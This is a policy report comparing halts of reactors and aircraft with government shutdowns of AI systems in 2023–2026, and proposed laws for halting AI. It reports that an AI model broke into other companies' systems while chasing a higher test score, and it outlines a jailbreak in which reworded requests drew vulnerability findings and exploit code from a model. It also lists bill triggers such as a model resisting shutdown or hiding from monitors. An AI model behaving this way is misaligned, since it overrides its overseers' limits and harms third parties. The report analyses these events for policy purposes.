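This is strong evidence against closing the German reactors early and burning coal instead, but weaker evidence against the three-month moratorium of March 2011. A short halt does less harm and gives a regulator time to find a fault and have it repaired, which can make a reactor safer for the rest of its life. The break-even calculation doesn't include that benefit. An average accident rate is also a poor guide to the risk from a reactor with a known defect.

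### Cold weather in Japan

A nuclear shutdown can cause deaths by raising electricity prices as well as by increasing pollution. After Fukushima, Japanese utilities replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, treated the price rise as a natural experiment because the accident, rather than a change in consumer demand, had caused it. They found that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that more people died in very cold weather.

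The authors concluded that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the Fukushima accident. The abstract of the 2021 journal version omits this comparison. The comparison was a poor test of the decision to stop the reactors, since stopping them could not undo the accident. The relevant benefit was the chance of preventing another one, which the comparison did not measure.

The result also depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that reduced electricity use after the disaster, including official appeals to save power. It covers only one kind of harm, and extra deaths from burning more fossil fuel would be additional.

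### What shareholders and passengers did

Share prices give the quickest measure of what an aircraft grounding costs. Economists usually compare a company's return on the day of some news with the return they would have expected given how the whole market moved. In *The Relationship Between the Equity Return Levels of Airline Companies*, Mansur, Cochran and Froio (1989) did this for US airlines when the FAA grounded the DC-10 in June 1979. They found that prices adjusted immediately and that investors distinguished between airlines according to how many DC-10s each owned. But share prices show what shareholders expected to lose, which differs from the cost to the public because, when passengers switch airlines, the gain to one airline partly offsets the loss to the other.

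*Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that when a fatal crash raised doubts about an aircraft's structure, its manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in market value. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, and that market forces also penalized unsafe design. The figure is an average for crashes and does not isolate the cost of a grounding.

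Boeing's losses from the 737 MAX were much larger. Its share price fell sharply after the second crash, before the FAA grounded the aircraft. In January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, made up of compensation for airlines and higher production costs, and reported its first annual loss since 1997. Boeing made that estimate ten months before the FAA cleared the aircraft. The estimate does not measure the cost of the FAA's order, because other countries had already grounded most of the fleet and Boeing would have had to repair the aircraft in any case.

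Passengers seem to return to an aircraft type fairly quickly after a crash. In *After the Crash*, Barnett and LoFaso (1983) used airlines' market shares to estimate how many travellers avoided the DC-10 after the Chicago crash, adjusting for other changes that could distort a before-and-after comparison. They could detect no resistance to flying it less than a year after the crash, though market shares could miss a small group of travellers who still refused.

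The result also does not show that the grounding restored confidence. Memories may have faded, and, according to The Air Current, McDonnell Douglas worked with its advertising agency on a worldwide campaign to repair the aircraft's reputation.

### What replaces the halted technology

The harm to the public from a grounding or shutdown depends heavily on what people use instead. More than 70 per cent of the cost in the 2020 German study came from deaths caused by air pollution. If wind or solar had replaced all the lost nuclear power, that part of the cost would have almost disappeared.

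Spare capacity prevents blackouts when reactors shut down, but the replacement power can still do harm. Power companies generally run their cheapest plants first, so the idle ones tend to be expensive and often burn fossil fuels. When the NRC shut five reactors in March 1979, for example, some of their owners burned oil instead.

The harm also depends on how much is halted at once. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled a year in which every US reactor was shut and coal, gas and oil plants replaced the lost power. They estimated 5,200 additional deaths from pollution, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*.

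A grounded airliner usually has a safer replacement. Airlines can put passengers in empty seats on other flights, swap in other aircraft or delay retiring old ones, and all of these aircraft have their own safety approval. Travellers may face higher fares and cancelled flights, but they do not have to travel in a much more dangerous way.

A Cato Institute article argues that if safety measures make flying too expensive, more people will drive, and the extra road deaths could outnumber the lives saved in the air. This is a serious objection to a long grounding that removes a large share of all seats, especially on routes short enough to drive, but it has little force against grounding six 787s or a fleet of freighters.

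Substitutes are hardest to find when an airline depends on one type of aircraft, as Air New Zealand did when its DC-10s were grounded in 1979. Buying new aircraft is also slow. Boeing and Airbus together hold 88 per cent of the airliner market, according to the University of St. Thomas, so an airline that loses a Boeing model has essentially one other large supplier, Airbus, whose customers are already waiting for their own orders.

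## AI systems halted by governments, 2023–2026

Governments have so far stopped AI systems mostly with laws written for other purposes. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks, and California took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company shut both down worldwide for more than two weeks. California's was the only one of the three authorities that had licensed the system it stopped.

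### ChatGPT and Cruise, 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training the system on people's personal data, did not tell them about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

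The Garante published its restart conditions within two weeks. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to this use, give them a way to have false information corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. It had until September to add stronger age checks. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI could meet the conditions quickly because they mostly concerned notices, forms and settings, and did not require retraining the model.

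On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, effective immediately. It found that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

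The department said Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played all of it. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging. Like the NRC at Davis-Besse, the department had relied on a company's account of its own equipment. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension and soon changed the software, but restoring the department's trust was harder. The company never regained those California permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

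### From launch to shutdown in four days

In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete cyberattacks. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards.

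Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way of prompting an AI model that gets around its safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

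Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the problem only as a national security threat. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

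Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

The government issued its order about a day after Jassy's call, and Anthropic complied in less than five hours. In 1979, the NRC gave reactors 48 hours to shut down because a hot reactor needs time to cool. Anthropic could withdraw its models from every country in one evening because it and its cloud partners controlled the computers that ran them.

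### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Monday 15 June they met Commerce Department officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

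On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what criteria had to be met to restore access, and who would decide (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They requested answers by 26 June.

On that day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, allowing more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense if the government was mainly concerned about who had access, since it could approve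 a list of organisations but not hundreds of millions of members of the public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers found

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She wrote that the model at first refused to look for security problems in code with known flaws, but did similar work when the researchers reworded the request.

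Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tried could also produce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If so, attackers could still use other models to do everything shown in the report after Fable was shut down.

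This is the strongest evidence against the order, but it covers only the results in Amazon's report, not what the same technique would have produced on harder targets. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Administration officials believed it opened up the model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A test on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find could settle the disagreement, but neither side has described one.

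Anthropic's description also changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code. The company acknowledged the code on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks.

More than 80 security specialists sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June, and the number of signatories later reached about 100. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. Moussouris thought the behaviour in the report was just what defenders need from a model, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Her view carries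 more weight because she had read the report, but Anthropic had chosen her to review it.

The case for the order starts from Anthropic's own decision that Mythos 5 was too risky to release to the public. Fable was the same model behind safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable might pose a risk serious enough for a government to act on, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. An export attorney argued in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that officials who suspect that foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability should stop access first and judge the technical merits later.

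An immediately effective NRC order follows the same logic. That logic is easier to defend in the first few days, when officials have only a worrying report, than after two weeks of testing. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was simple enough for government testers to repeat within days.

### The government's own account

Much of the detailed record comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the bypass look minor. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public. The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, according to Just Security. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

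Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not specify which military uses he meant. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks.

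White House adviser David Sacks gave a fuller explanation on social media. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026) recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said the first call included no details. Both accounts could be partly true, because Amodei argued during Friday's calls that the bypass was narrow, and officials may have taken this as a refusal.

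The Commerce Department came closest to giving its own account of the order on 14 July, when Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler appeared before a House committee. Kessler runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. His prepared statement, published in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), covered fines, tariffs and foreign software in cars but did not mention Anthropic. Under questioning, he denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

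Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, which tests frontier models for the government, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached this view of the old safeguards by 12 June, it would be hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, but Anthropic does not say when the tests took place. Earlier in June officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of the findings.

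### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Kessler said such notices do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. Lutnick also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

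Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such use is probably not a release. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Lutnick's order covered all foreigners, but the rule he cited concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries.

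Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about such copying. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The order was easier to justify for any foreign employees at Anthropic who worked directly with the weights.

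The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary route to judicial review. A company therefore has less protection than a reactor owner, who can at least demand a hearing on an emergency order.

### Political pressure

The administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government told federal agencies to stop using the models and declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

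Sacks denied any link between that dispute and the export controls, but other officials made his denial harder to believe. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Kahn (2026) reported that an unnamed source told Axios the company had made things worse by choosing Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat".

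Anthropic and the government also had a security dispute unrelated to the Pentagon contract. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The Amazon report may therefore have triggered a measure that officials already wanted.

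Officials said they left other companies' models alone because none had reached Mythos's level. This is a coherent reason to treat the underlying model differently, but it does not explain why this bypass justified a halt if the bypass produced only what weaker models could do. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export limits on frontier models might sometimes be warranted but wanted Congress to set clear rules for them.

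On 2 June, ten days before the halt, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. At the July hearing, Kessler warned that companies that did not follow the voluntary route now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

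The shutdown alarmed politicians abroad whose countries depended on American models. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. After the FAA suspended the DC-10 in 1979, European regulators inspected their own airlines' DC-10s and let them fly again, but regulators in Europe had no way to turn Fable back on.

### The terms of the return

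Lutnick's first letter named no restart conditions that Anthropic could work through. His letter of 30 June listed three commitments the company had made, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm:

- to look for security risks in its models and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
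- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic also made one technical change, adding a new classifier to Fable's safeguards. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic says the new one stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Requests it blocks go to the older Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, much as Moussouris had warned when she said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

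Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The fix addressed one technique, and the officials who had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass accepted much less. Anthropic had argued from the start that it relied on "defense in depth", as reactors do, so an attacker with one narrow jailbreak would still face other barriers. Nobody has publicly shown that the Amazon technique defeated several of Fable's safeguards at once.

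The commitments are much vaguer than Denton's conditions for restarting the five reactors in 1979. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. In August the U.S. Senate (2026) was still asking the administration, by letter, to explain its policy on limiting access to models.

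### A scale for jailbreaks

On 12 June there was no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that it was developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

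- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

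According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would presumably rate CJS-0 no matter how easy it was to use. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about this score. Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. This rule limits later attempts to play down a finding, but it does not help if the first score is wrong.

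*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes similar measures but gives the assessment to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and match the response to the risk, from a repair to cutting off public access. Anthropic has promised to start protective measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but its announcements do not link any severity level to withdrawing a model. A regulator would need that link to turn the scale into a rule for halts.

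### Compared with aircraft and reactors

| Halt | Speed | Evidence at the time | Political pressure | Industry response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five US reactors, 1979 | 5 days after the NRC understood the error; 138 after the first report | A known calculation error, with excess stress confirmed at one plant | Oil shortages favoured keeping them running | Owners complied; one asked the NRC to rescind its order |
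| German reactors, 2011 | 4 days after the Fukushima earthquake | An accident abroad; no new fault in the plants | Protests and a state election | RWE complied, then sued and won |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash | Two crashes with similar flight paths, and a known software hazard | Foreign groundings and calls from Congress | Boeing defended the aircraft, then recommended a halt |
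| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 10 days after the data leak | The leak, and apparent breaches of privacy law | A deputy prime minister called the order excessive | OpenAI blocked access and met the conditions |
| Cruise, 2023 | 22 days after the accident | An injury, and a disputed account of it | City officials had opposed the taxis' expansion | Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About a day after Amazon's call | A report of a bypass; no publicly confirmed attack | An existing feud, and pressure from security agencies | Anthropic complied, objected and negotiated |

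The Fable order came faster than any other in the table, and the public evidence for it was among the weakest. Unlike the NRC's 1979 orders, Lutnick's letter did not describe the flaw. In this it resembles Hesse's orders against the Biblis reactors, which failed in court.

Acting on weak evidence probably did less harm in Fable's case than in the reactors'. Most users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model the same evening, whereas replacing the reactors' power meant burning more coal. But organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems had no equal substitute, and some lost two weeks of that work.

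## Proposed powers to halt AI, and whether aviation and nuclear power are good models

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, members of Congress, the governor of California and a legal scholar all called for new ways to stop dangerous AI systems. Some cited the FAA or the NRC as an example to follow. Neither of the two main bills in Congress appears to have become law by early December. The comparison with aircraft and reactors works fairly well for a model that one company runs on computers it controls, but poorly for one that anyone can copy.

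### Anthropic's version of the FAA

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation like the FAA's on 10 June, two days before the US government halted two of the company's models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails them. He limited this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

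The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would examine their models. A government agency, which the framework does not name, could act if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
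- the evaluator was not independent or qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also listed ways for lawmakers to restrain the agency. They could require it to sue for each remedy, with temporary measures available in an emergency, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second restraint would make the agency much weaker than the FAA, whose Administrator can ground an aircraft if he or she believes an emergency exists. If the evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own staff had found, the agency could not act on it.

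OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said that the proposed evaluator could not block a release and that most of what the system would need, including risk thresholds and organisations able to assess models, did not yet exist.

### A kill switch at Homeland Security

In July an OpenAI model broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the incident when they introduced a bill on 23 July, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026).

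The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep a working means of stopping their models. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The bill applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that sell access to them and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

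The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended behaviour by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

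Three of the four require no injury or damage, but the incident must already have happened. A flaw that engineers found by analysis, like the 1979 error in the reactor pipe calculations, would not be enough. A jailbreak would probably not be enough either, since a model that answers a person's harmful request is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own.

The definition also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and the July break-in began with a test. A court might well decide that hacking another company falls outside the test, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion covers the break-in, which the sponsors themselves cited.

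A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no conditions for ending one. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

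### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more elaborate bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone develop or release certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The harm need not have happened. Help with a weapon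 counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". That test would have been central to the June 2026 dispute over whether weaker models could do the same work as Fable 5.

An emergency order would go through up to three stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days.
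2. The developer may request a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, the same phrase the NRC uses for its emergency orders.
3. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written reasons, before the provisional one ends. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

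A model could therefore be offline for 135 days (45 + 90) before the Secretary had to reassess the facts. But every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria or the danger passed. The developer could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days.

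In June, these rules would have given Anthropic a clearer way to get the suspension of Fable 5 lifted, but not quick court review. No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order followed. The 18-day suspension would have ended weeks before the provisional period did. An airline, by contrast, can challenge an FAA emergency order in a court of appeals immediately.

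The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit improvised halts, but an official could try to avoid the rule by citing a different reason, such as the export-control grounds the Commerce Department used in June.

The Act's coverage is another weak point, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. The sponsors' summary says officials could raise that threshold, but does not mention lowering it. Anthropic's framework says developers may need less computation to train dangerous models in future. Some of those models would then fall outside the Act.

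LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### A commission, a state panel and the European power

In September the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a new agency modeled partly on the NRC (Sunstein 2026, *The AI Regulatory Commission*). Its five members would have power to investigate, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". That wording is broader than the FRONTIER Act's because it would cover catastrophic threats that are not imminent. Sunstein thought courts should "probably" be able to review the orders, and he left open whether the commission should license AI companies.

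Sunstein would prefer a commission independent of the President, to reduce political pressure, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow one. He suggests that the President could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. He also suggests that the commission should generally weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules, which the NRC is not allowed to do when it decides what adequate protection requires.

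California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that month. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, reported that it called for an expert panel to develop new safety measures. Convening a panel does not give the state power to halt a model, and recent history suggests that a strict law would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

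The European Union already has a legal power to halt AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

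| Proposal or law | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Review | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An unnamed agency, perhaps through a court | A failed or missing evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | None fixed, except for temporary measures | Fast-track court review | Correct the violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | None | The Secretary; the D.C. Circuit | Not stated |
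| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | A hearing in the department, then federal courts | Criteria stated in each order |
| Sunstein's commission | Perhaps five commissioners | An imminent or catastrophic threat | Not stated | Courts, "probably" | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | None fixed | EU courts | Not fixed in advance |

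### What the older regulators can offer

The FAA and the NRC can act at once, and they know the equipment because their engineers approved the designs, receive reports of faults and can ask for the calculations. The FRONTIER Act would build some of this knowledge for AI by making the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations with access to their unredacted records. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But the hiring requirement covers only companies that have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so the Secretary would have less warning of risks at smaller companies.

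Aviation also has an investigator separate from the regulator. The NTSB criticised the FAA's oversight after the DC-10 crash in 1979, which an agency investigating its own decisions might not have done. The AI Kill Switch Act would give investigative powers to Homeland Security, the same department that would order shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists no accident investigator. A separate investigator would be among the easier parts of the aviation system to copy, because it doesn't need a settled technical standard to start work.

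Older regulators can also give a company a list of repairs and let it restart once they are finished. Among the American proposals, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to this.

### No agreed design standard

An aircraft has to match its type certificate, and a reactor has to withstand a specified earthquake. No equivalent standard defines a safe AI model. Engineers know how much stress a pipe can bear, but nobody can yet calculate how many attempts it will take to get past a model's safeguards.

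However, regulators have often acted without a clear breach of a standard, as the FAA did with the DC-10 and the 737 MAX. The NRC's standard, "adequate protection", meant little until the agency and the courts had spent decades applying it. A regulator can stop an AI model on evidence of a specific danger and work out a general standard later.

The missing standard causes more trouble when the halt has to end. In June, the White House demanded early on that all of Anthropic's frontier models have safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require officials to write down their criteria, which would expose such a demand early but would not stop officials from making it.

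### Open-ended uses

An airliner carries people between airports within limits set out in its manual, so the FAA can estimate its accident rate per flight hour. People use a frontier model to write software, study medicine, draft contracts and do things its developer did not anticipate. Tests cover only a small part of these uses, and a shutdown interrupts all of them, including harmless and even protective ones.

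Supporters of a halt power can reply that a regulator need not judge every use. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both limit the power to a few kinds of catastrophe. A halt can also be much narrower for software than for a machine. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could apply only to certain people, purposes or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. The AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. In 2024, the FAA similarly grounded only the 737-9s that had a door plug.

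This answers the complaint that a shutdown is too blunt, but it does not solve the testing problem, because officials can disable a dangerous ability only if they know the model has it.

### Copies and competitors

A grounded aircraft stays where it is, but an AI model's weights are a file. Once a developer publishes them or a thief steals them, other people can run the model on their own computers. To limit this, the FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of a model and to later models that developers train largely on its outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it, but it cannot reach an unconnected person abroad who has already downloaded the weights.

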